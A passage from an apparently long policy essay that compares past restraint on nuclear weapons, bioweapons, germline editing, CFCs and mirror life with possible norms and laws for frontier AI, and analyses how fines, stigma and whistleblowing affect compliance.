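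| Mirror life | Small so far | A few specialist laboratories | Partly, through papers and grants | Scientists' own unwillingness |

### Nuclear weapons

The world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. Few people had expected them to stay unused. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some would go off within ten years.

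Deterrence is the usual explanation for why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. A government that attacks a nuclear-armed enemy can expect a nuclear attack in return, so its own expected harm (H in the decision rule) is enormous. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), objects that leaders also held back when nobody could retaliate in kind. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming lead. It later fought in Vietnam without nuclear weapons, although it dropped conventional bombs with the explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs. It also held back in 1991, when a small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert and would have killed few civilians. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, nor did the Soviet Union when it was losing in Afghanistan.

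Tannenwald attributes restraint in using nuclear weapons to a taboo that took years to form. During the Korean War and a 1954 crisis over Quemoy and Matsu, islands off the Chinese coast, some senior American officials talked openly about using nuclear weapons. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, top officials hardly discussed using them. Her article *Stigmatizing the Bomb* partly credits a worldwide grassroots movement against the weapons for the taboo.

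Deterrence can explain some of these cases too. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, point out that a state without nuclear weapons may have a nuclear-armed ally, and that a government may fear setting a precedent for later wars. They also recount Tannenwald's reading of the Korean War, in which President Eisenhower's advisers thought atomic weapons could halt the Chinese counteroffensive, but he held back because he worried about public reaction at home and abroad. If so, the norm worked through other people's disapproval, whether or not Eisenhower shared it. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, not that it accounts for most of the restraint.

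Survey experiments try to separate the two explanations by describing an enemy that cannot retaliate in kind. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory. The odds of success varied between groups, while the expected number of civilian deaths stayed the same. 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both strikes had a 90% chance of working, and 51% did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance. The paper concluded that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is weak and that Americans judge them largely by their military usefulness.

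Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, raised the stakes. Their respondents read a mock news story in which Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and gets stuck. The president can push on to Tehran, which would cost another 20,000 American lives, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. Respondents read about one of three bombings, and The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) gives the results:

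| Type of bombing | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |

The first two bombings kill the same number of people, so the 11-point gap between them measures the aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. Multiplying the deaths by twenty lowered support by only another eight points. About 59% of respondents said they would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike, whichever death toll they had read. Sagan called this the study's most shocking finding, according to Stanford News (2017).

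Another version of the survey added a peace deal that would strip Iran's supreme leader of political power but let him remain a spiritual leader. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, reports that 41% chose the deal and 40% still chose to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon. Preble attributes the choice to strike to a hunger for vengeance, since the strike was no longer necessary to save the soldiers.

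In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 Americans a similar scenario and varied the number of soldiers at risk. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 14% when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths and 50% when it gave a figure of 40,000. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 15% to 36%. Respondents with the most punitive views on matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with the least punitive.

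These results suggest that for many people the norm against a nuclear strike outweighs a small gain but not a large one. The surveys may still underestimate the taboo, because listing a nuclear strike among the options makes people consider something the taboo would normally keep out of mind. Voters also do not order nuclear strikes. Goddard and Larkin cite a rerun of one of the experiments, in which norms against targeting civilians did constrain opinion. They also cite a study of Cold War war games in which officials worried about being seen as warmongers.

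The norm is now under strain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026 (Woolf, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, 2026). In August, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to put more emphasis on limited strikes and on tactical weapons, which are usually less powerful and meant for regional wars. The head of US Strategic Command said the main aim was to deter enemies from using such weapons.

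Whether the norm survives this change could depend on exactly what it forbids. If people think nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves, a small, accurate one is as unacceptable as a large one. But Goddard and Larkin warn that if people object only to killing civilians, precise weapons could make nuclear use acceptable.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, and nearly 190 states have joined. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

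The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The country lost little by doing so. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also have helped poorer states more than a superpower. Self-interest alone could justify the decision, though many people also found the weapons repugnant.

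The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation whose laboratories worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. No inspector could correct that belief, which in an assurance game is reason enough to break an agreement.

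Outsiders struggled to prove the breach. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West got its first detailed inside account only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Diplomats later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

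For the Soviet leadership, the probability of a penalty (p) was close to zero. The norm led it to hide and deny the work instead of defending it, but it still built the weapons. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a study of technologies that people declined to exploit, calls this the best example of governments doing in secret what others would condemn. Thousands of people knew enough to expose the breach, but for years nobody did, so the norm inside the programme was too weak to make up for the lack of inspectors.

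### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen points, made this much easier after 2012. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with it until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

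He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. The medical benefit was slight, because although the twins' father had HIV, clinics can already wash sperm to keep the virus from reaching the embryo. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can likewise avoid it by testing their embryos. He Jiankui himself had more to gain, since he would be the first to create gene-edited babies.

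He Jiankui seems to have misjudged how his colleagues would react. He had prepared publicity videos, and he told a conference in Hong Kong that he felt proud. He could also point to a 2017 report by the American national academies of science and medicine, which accepted that trials might one day be allowed under strict conditions. When a norm only postpones a practice, each scientist can decide when it has become acceptable.

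The condemnation of He Jiankui was swift and nearly unanimous. He lost his university post, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. But several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and none had warned the public. The births of the gene-edited babies became known because he wanted publicity, and a researcher who cared less about fame could have kept them secret.

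Since then, governments have backed the norm with penalties. China changed its criminal law in 2021, and implanting an edited embryo can now lead to up to seven years in prison. Since 2015, the US Congress has used spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for trials involving edited embryos, so nobody can get approval for one. A 2020 review found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice and none explicitly permitted it.

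Investors are now testing the norm. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Condemnation works well against a scientist who wants fame, because it denies him that fame. It may deter a company less if wealthy parents will pay for its services despite scientists' disapproval.

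### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Many American shoppers stopped buying spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. But consumers had no easy alternative to refrigerators, and other uses of CFCs kept growing. By the mid-1980s, world production had recovered.

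The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then changed the payoffs. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The protocol also banned members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. This penalty grows as more countries join. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out but would lose 15 in trade if all its trading partners joined, and proportionately less if fewer did. Once more than two thirds of them have joined, the country does better to join too, which raises the penalty for the remaining holdouts. The trade measures could therefore start a cascade like the ones that norms produce, without changing anyone's values.

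Poorer countries still had reason to object, because rich ones had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India, which had refused to join without such help, soon joined. The fund has since paid out billions of dollars. Penalties alone might eventually have persuaded these countries to join, but the payments made it cheaper for them to comply.

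Substitutes made it cheaper for industry to give up CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted controls for years, but it backed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. They were only about 2% of its sales, and it expected to sell the replacements. The limits also covered foreign producers, so DuPont did not have to fear losing the market to them. In the decision rule, both F and G fell.

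Countries also had a reason to restrain CFCs because the chemicals endangered their own people. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that phasing down CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If other countries acted too, the benefits would exceed $3.5 trillion. On these figures, the United States was better off cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

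Some companies cheated, but scientists could detect it from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, which governments thought nobody was making any more, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had used the banned chemical because it was cheaper. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019.

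By 2022, countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol. According to a United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has built a mirror organism.

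In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away. They recommended that researchers not try to build one, and that funders not support such work, unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe.

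People took the warning seriously partly because some of the scientists behind it had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped after studying the risks. She presumably had always wanted to avoid causing a plague, so her case shows how a change in beliefs can lead to restraint without a change in values.

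Philanthropists have since funded further discussion through a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and scientists met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025 to examine the risks. That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Researchers still disagree about which earlier steps to restrict. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would help chemists make drugs but would also be a step towards building a mirror cell.

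Researchers have given up little so far by holding back, because mirror-image drugs can be made without a mirror organism. Only a few specialist laboratories have the skills to make progress toward a mirror cell, and others can follow much of their work through their papers and grant applications. Restraint will be harder to maintain if building a mirror cell becomes cheap enough for someone who never took part in these discussions.

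### Were the abandoned technologies worth much?

A list of abandoned technologies can make restraint look easier than it is, because some of them were never worth much. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) collects dozens of candidates, including nuclear-powered aircraft, which were dangerous and expensive. Another is the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which had no obvious target. Governments that gave up these projects may have judged the costs sensibly, but they had little incentive to continue.

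Maas also sees the opposite bias. People remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they cancelled, and they may assume that a cancelled weapon could never have worked. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. His oddest example is the mechanised sawmill, which nobody pursued in England for centuries because a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had banned it deterred investors.

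AI Impacts tried to address the first bias by choosing technologies with large potential value. One was geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimated the benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Another was nuclear power, which safety rules have made about ten times as expensive to build in the United States. The third was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

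The study's main uncertainty is who could have collected these gains. A vaccine maker would not have earned much more by selling the same doses a month earlier, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which nobody can charge for. This problem is smaller for geoengineering, because a country that received only 2% of the benefits would get $20–200 billion a year, more than the whole cost. Governments still did not pursue it, citing a lack of safety research, which climate scientists and activists had helped to prevent.

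A small research community can suppress a topic that one respected member can later reopen. The taboo on geoengineering was strong until the editor of a leading climate journal broke it. The number of papers on the subject then grew more than twentyfold in two years, according to AI Impacts.

The norms on genome editing and mirror life have not yet been tested against large profits, and biological weapons offered the United States little it didn't already have. CFCs were profitable, but producers could sell substitutes. Nuclear weapons are the best example of people forgoing something they badly wanted, since the United States lost in Vietnam without using them, though nobody can say that using them would have won the war. None of the five cases shows people giving up a large private gain that had no substitute and that they could have taken in secret.

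### How far the analogies apply to AI

Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in that a few powerful organisations control it, and each fears what the others will do. But the norm against using nuclear weapons did not stop governments from building them by the thousand. An equivalent norm for AI would let a company train a dangerous model and use it to automate research, as long as it did not release the model. Using a nuclear weapon is also a single, unmistakable act that a leader must order, whereas a developer automates its research gradually, through many small decisions that outsiders do not see.

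The Soviet biological programme is a closer warning about how AI development could be hidden, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same data centre can serve customers or train a dangerous model. AI Impacts points out that it may be hard to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. But a frontier AI data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, because it needs huge amounts of electricity and specialised chips. The greater difference is that Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, whereas a government that renounced the most capable AI might give up a decisive military and economic lead.

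AI researchers, like geneticists, belong to a profession whose members know one another and care about their reputations. He Jiankui's colleagues could take away much of what he wanted by condemning him, but they could not have done so if investors had been offering him billions. A breach could also do more harm in AI. He Jiankui's breach harmed a few children and their families, and the norm survived it. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a norm as effective as the one on genome editing would not be enough.

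The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for incentives, and AI has some of the features that helped it work. A few companies make the advanced chips that developers need, so governments could deny them to holdouts as they denied CFCs. A rule that binds every developer would also lower F, as the protocol did for DuPont. But scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air, and they had years to find its source because the emissions only delayed the ozone layer's recovery. Unchecked AI research cannot be detected this way. Developers also lack a full substitute. Specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could provide some of frontier AI's benefits, but they would not satisfy a company that wants to automate all intellectual work.

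Mirror life is the closest match to AI in how the warning arose, because in both cases researchers raised the alarm about their own field before anyone had built the dangerous thing. The mirror life warning was much better timed, however, since AI already has a large body of research and many people with careers invested in it. Maas finds that past restraint was easier when a technology's benefits were distant and uncertain and it had no profitable uses in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker in AI. Public dislike has become more of a force since then, but AI companies compete with one another and sell each new model while developing the next.

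A norm aimed only at full recursive self-improvement would have more in common with the mirror-life norm, because OpenAI concedes that it has no safe way to achieve it yet, and today's products do not depend on it. But the early steps are already profitable, since the agents that speed up research also write software for paying customers. There is also less time, since the mirror-life scientists thought they had at least ten years, while OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

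## Do penalties weaken or strengthen the willingness to comply?

Condemnation and punishment have often been used together, as they were against He Jiankui. But the decision rule leaves out the possibility that a penalty also changes the norm cost (N). Economists call it crowding out when a payment or penalty weakens a moral motive for the same act, and crowding in when it strengthens one.

A fine backfires if it lowers the norm cost by more than it raises the expected penalty (p × L). Suppose a developer's norm cost is 30, and a new fine adds an expected penalty of 10 but halves the norm cost. The total deterrent then falls from 30 to 25, so the developer is more likely to proceed than it was without the fine.

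### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at 4 p.m. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups there for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The fine was less than a babysitter's hourly wage, and parents already paid about $380 a month per child. At the start of week 17, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

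| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen a teacher's waiting with their child as a kindness they should not abuse. Once the fine put a price on waiting, parents could buy as much of it as they liked without feeling guilty.

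Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve conscience. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents could infer from the 10-shekel fine that they faced nothing worse. That would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents still believed the owner was lenient. The data fit both explanations, and Gneezy and Rustichini do not choose between them.

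Offers of money can weaken moral motives too. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published surveys on whether Swiss residents would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of 305 residents would accept the site without payment, but only 24.6% would if they were paid. In another survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the payment made no difference.

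Residents who would have accepted the site as a civic duty were apparently unwilling to sell their consent. But they were answering a hypothetical question, and some may have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous. The Swiss do not object to all compensation. In a later national poll, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% agreed with rewarding the host region as long as the reward was not excessive, though it is easier to approve a reward for another region than to accept nuclear waste in one's own.

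### When fines work as intended

A review by Frey, a leading proponent of crowding theory, found compelling evidence of both crowding out and crowding in, and concluded that these effects can sometimes outweigh the ordinary effect of a price. The review does not imply that most fines backfire.

The famous day-care result is also open to some doubt. In 2020, researchers described the day-care situation and a similar one about income tax to online respondents. Fines made respondents less willing to come late or cheat on their taxes, and hardly affected their moral motives. When the fines ended, respondents went back to their original answers. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what the Haifa parents did, but the Swiss surveys also relied on what people said.

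A real fine also reduced late pick-ups in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the town's 32 municipal centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, the first year of the fine. They attribute the drop to several differences from the Haifa fine. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff rather than the cost of lateness. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

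The town introduced all these features together, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The threat of exclusion fits the explanation that does not depend on conscience, because with that threat in place, parents in Asnières could not conclude that a small fine was the worst that could happen.

The size of an incentive matters as well. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those offered an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. A small fine is therefore the riskiest kind, because it can turn a moral question into a commercial one without costing enough to deter anyone.

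### What a law tells people

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams helped develop the theory of expressive law, which holds that a statute can change behaviour through its message as well as its penalties. Sunstein emphasised that a law can turn social norms against an act by declaring it unacceptable. McAdams emphasised that a law can inform people about what others approve of, which they often misjudge. Because legislators depend on voters, a new ban is evidence that many people condemn the act. People who want others' approval then have a reason to stop, even if nobody enforces the ban.

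Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, cite evidence from Britain's Covid lockdown. Many more survey respondents believed that most people approved of the measures after the government introduced them. This change in beliefs, rather than the weakly enforced rules themselves, was associated with people travelling less.

People also draw conclusions from how a penalty is chosen. In a laboratory game that Bénabou and Tirole describe, a mild penalty for not contributing to a common fund had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but raised contributions when the players had voted for it. The votes led players to expect that others would contribute.

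A penalty can also lead people to think that others aren't cooperating. In another game, a third party who had watched an earlier round could impose sanctions for low effort. Players who had worked hard took the sanctions as a sign that their partner was shirking, and they reduced their own effort. In an assurance game between AI labs, a sudden heavy penalty could similarly convince a cautious lab that its rivals were about to race. A law imposing such a penalty would do less damage if it also let the lab check what its rivals were doing.

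### Honour, stigma and the size of a fine

Bénabou and Tirole explain many of these results with a model in which people infer one another's motives from their acts. In simplified form, a person complies if

v + y + R > c

Here v is the person's moral motive, y is the material incentive to comply (such as avoiding a fine), and c is the cost of complying. R is the gain in reputation, which depends on how much more moral people think compliers are than everyone else:

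R = μ × (average v of those who comply − average v of those who do not)

where μ is how much people care about their reputation.

A fine changes who complies, which changes what compliance reveals about a person. Suppose μ is 1 and a field has 100 researchers. Of these, 10 have no scruples about unchecked automation (v is 0), 80 have moderate scruples (v is about 5), and 10 have strong scruples (v is 10).

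| Who complies | Average v of those who comply | Average v of the rest | Reputational gain (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten with strong scruples | 10 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Those ten and half of the moderate group | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone except the ten without scruples | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |

People who comply earn honour when few others do, and people who don't comply face stigma when nearly everyone else does. When half comply, neither choice reveals much about a person's character. A fine that raises compliance from 10% to 50% therefore loses part of its effect because complying earns less honour, while one that raises it from 50% to 90% becomes more effective because the stigma of not complying grows. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that material incentives do little to encourage heroic acts, such as risking one's life for a stranger, but are very effective at encouraging ordinary decency, such as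 paying taxes.

In this version of the model, concern for reputation can weaken a fine's effect but cannot reverse it, so the model does not explain what happened in Haifa. A reversal requires people to differ in how much they care about money or reputation, as well as in their morals. Observers then cannot tell whether someone complied out of principle or to avoid the fine.

People can also infer what a government knows from the size of a penalty. A mild penalty can reassure people who are unsure whether others comply, because it suggests that most do so anyway. When people are unsure how much harm an act does, a severe penalty can serve as a warning. Developers may be unsure of both, so they could take California's maximum fine of $1 million as a sign that officials either trust the industry or consider the danger minor.

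An unpopular law can damage a norm for a long time. Bénabou and Tirole cite research on local taxes in Britain, where evasion was initially about 3%. In 1990 the government replaced a tax based on property with a poll tax that many people thought unfair, and evasion rose to about 15%. The government abandoned the poll tax after three years, but as in Haifa, the earlier behaviour did not quickly return, and evasion was still above its original level in 2009.

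Effects like these are hard to foresee. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* concludes that this difficulty limits what governments can do to promote good norms or suppress bad ones. A legislature that wants to change a norm should therefore choose a rule that would still be worth having even if the norm did not change.

### Laws that nobody reports

A law also depends on people's willingness to report those who break it. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, cite a 2014 survey of fraud in which tips uncovered 42.2% of cases and law enforcement agencies only 2.2%. In their model, people choose how far to go in a harmful behaviour, such as selling unsafe products, and then work with a partner. Partners benefit less from working together the more their behaviour differs. The law sets a limit, and people who obey it can report a partner who does not. Offenders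 stay silent because an investigation would expose them too.

Acemoglu and Jackson use "norm" to mean the behaviour that people expect of one another, whether or not they approve of it. *Norms in Law and Economics* uses the word more narrowly, for behaviour that people's attitudes support.

The same law can succeed or fail depending on how many people already obey it. Suppose that breaking a law gains a company 4, the fine is 10, and officials catch 5% of offenders on their own. If 90% of the company's partners would report a breach, the chance of a fine is 90.5%, and the expected fine of about 9 deters the company. If only 10% would report it, the chance is 14.5%, and the expected fine of about 1.5 is too small to deter it. The company obeys only if at least 37% of its partners would report a breach.

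Acemoglu and Jackson show how a sudden, strict law can fail. Suppose firms usually take risks at a level of 6 out of 10, and a new law allows only 1. Established firms are exempt because they chose their behaviour before the law, and they could report a newcomer who breaks it. But the newcomer would then have to comply, which would leave them with a partner far more cautious than they are, so they stay silent. Newcomers expect this and break the law. As offenders, they cannot report the next generation.

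If the law instead allowed 5.5 at first, then 5, and so on, each generation could easily comply and would expect slightly safer behaviour from the next. The final limit could be just as strict, but people would obey it. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that this holds when officials catch few offenders without help and people care much more about matching their partners than about their own preferences.

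Acemoglu and Jackson's *Social norms and enforcement laws* gives smoking as an example. Governments first banned it in public places such as restaurants, cinemas and bars, and then in offices, and norms changed along the way. Nobody knows whether a complete ban at the start would have failed, so the example illustrates the argument for tightening laws gradually but doesn't prove it.

A badly designed law can also make other laws harder to enforce. If half of a lab's researchers were breaking a rule against routine use of AI agents, they might be afraid to report a colleague for a secret training run. Researchers are the people most likely to notice serious offences, so legislators should avoid creating minor offences that would deter them from reporting.

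In the model, a moderately higher fine reduces the number of offenders, but it also makes those who remain offend more seriously, because they expect to work with other serious offenders. That may be acceptable for tax evasion, where the total amount evaded matters most, but it would be worse for AI if one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe.

### Must moral condemnation come first?

Geoffrey Miller claims that governments cannot effectively enforce restrictions on superintelligence unless people first condemn its development as immoral. He argues that enforcement ultimately depends on police officers and soldiers, who will not use force against determined developers unless they already believe the law is righteous. He points out that stigma accompanied campaigns against slavery, landmines and biological weapons.

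Acemoglu and Jackson's model supports part of this claim. If everyone in the industry expects the others to race, staff may not report breaches of a strict new limit. But the model also includes ways to enforce such a limit without moral condemnation. A fine of 100 in the earlier example would deter the company even if nobody reported it, because a 5% chance of paying 100 outweighs a gain of 4. Governments can also pay informants or offer amnesty to offenders who come forward. The US tax authority pays informants up to 30% of what it recovers, and one former banker received more than $100 million.

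Self-interest can also lead companies to report one another. A lab that obeyed a speed limit would lose customers to a rival that broke it, so it would want the government to catch the rival even if it had no moral objection to the violation. This works only if the lab can see what its rival is doing. When a company breaks the law in secret, its own staff are more likely than its rivals to report it.

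History also suggests that a law can come before the norm. Racial discrimination was common and widely accepted in the American South in the late 1950s. According to Acemoglu and Jackson, federal enforcement of civil rights laws then fundamentally changed the region's norms. The people whom the laws restrained did not have to condemn discrimination first, but a national movement had already persuaded many other Americans to do so. The case therefore does not show that governments can enforce a law that nobody believes in.

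Officials collect taxes and inspect factories without thinking offenders are evil. They need to accept that the law is legitimate and that enforcing it is their job. The AP-NORC survey, in which about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, suggests that an AI law could have this legitimacy without widespread hatred of developers. Miller's claim is more convincing for extreme measures, such as sending armed officers to seize a data centre.

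Trying to create stigma too early could also make a law harder to pass. One of Miller's critics argues that condemning people as evil works only once most of the public agrees. Disapproval deters people from eating meat in parts of India where most people are vegetarian, but in places where most people eat meat, a vegetarian who calls them evil mainly damages the vegetarian cause.

Miller replies that most people already worry about AI but do not realise that they are in the majority. If he is right, passing a law could help to create the stigma that he thinks has to come first, because the vote would publicly reveal how many people share the concern.

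### Executives, employees and officials

The parents in Haifa made their own decisions and paid their own fines. In a company, executives decide, employees do the work, and shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine. None of the experiments on parents, householders or laboratory volunteers shows how a board would weigh a fine against billions of dollars in profit.

The moral explanation for crowding out probably applies less to executives than to parents. Executives already have a duty to shareholders and are used to treating moral questions as financial ones, so many may feel less guilt for a fine to remove. The informational explanation applies more. A company that doesn't know how a government would react to a dangerous training run may fear a shutdown or a criminal case. A law that sets a maximum fine of $1 million may replace that fear with a small, predictable expense. The law can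 avoid this by also including a power to stop the project, as Asnières did by keeping the power to exclude a child.

A strong law can also help an executive who already wants to hold back. It doesn't change her values, but it makes them easier to act on. She no longer has to justify her restraint to shareholders who can see rivals moving ahead, because she can tell them that the alternative is illegal and that her rivals face the same limit.

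A company's fine gives employees little reason to stop feeling guilty about dangerous work, because they do not pay it. The law may strengthen their position by giving them an outside standard to cite and somewhere to report a breach. Stanford News (2014) applies Acemoglu and Jackson's argument to companies in a supply chain, where law-breaking firms do more illegal business if their partners break the law too. Similarly, if a lab hires only people who believe in racing, nobody may be willing to report it.

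Rewards could encourage reports, but only if the fines are large. If informants received 30% of the fine, as they can in American tax cases, California's maximum fine would earn them $300,000, while a European fine of $1.5 billion would earn them $450 million. The smaller reward might not compensate a researcher for losing their career. Rewards can also deprive informants of honour, since colleagues may suspect they acted for the money. Protection from dismissal and prosecution avoids that problem because it reduces the risk of reporting without paying informants.

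Enforcement officials neither profit from the project nor pay the fine, so crowding out has little direct effect on them. Their willingness to enforce the law depends more on whether they consider it legitimate, whether their superiors support them, and whether they hope to work for the industry later. A campaign that persuaded the public but not these officials could produce a law that is popular but not enforced. A small group of committed officials could enforce a law that most AI researchers disliked, if they could find the evidence themselves.

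### Whether to start with the norm or the law

Whether penalties or norms should come first depends on who can detect a breach. Officials can count advanced chips and inspect models that companies release, so a law on either could start with heavy penalties and let the norm develop later. But staff may be the only people who know when a lab secretly uses AI to automate research. A law against that needs some support inside the labs from the start, or rewards and protections for whistleblowers that are strong enough to make up for the lack of support.

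Legislators can get some of that support by first requiring what most developers already claim to do, such as testing models and reporting serious incidents. They could then tighten the limits as compliance becomes normal. But if the early penalties are tiny, companies may learn to treat them as a price for breaking the rules. And if the limits tighten too slowly, the technology may become dangerous before strict limits take effect.

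A government can reduce the first risk by starting with modest rules but severe penalties, including the power to stop a project. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, most people obey a modest rule, and a large enough fine eliminates the outcome in which many people break it together. The second risk is harder to avoid. Smoking bans had decades to change people's habits, but OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, which leaves time for only a few rounds of legislation.

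## Do companies keep voluntary limits when rivals press ahead?

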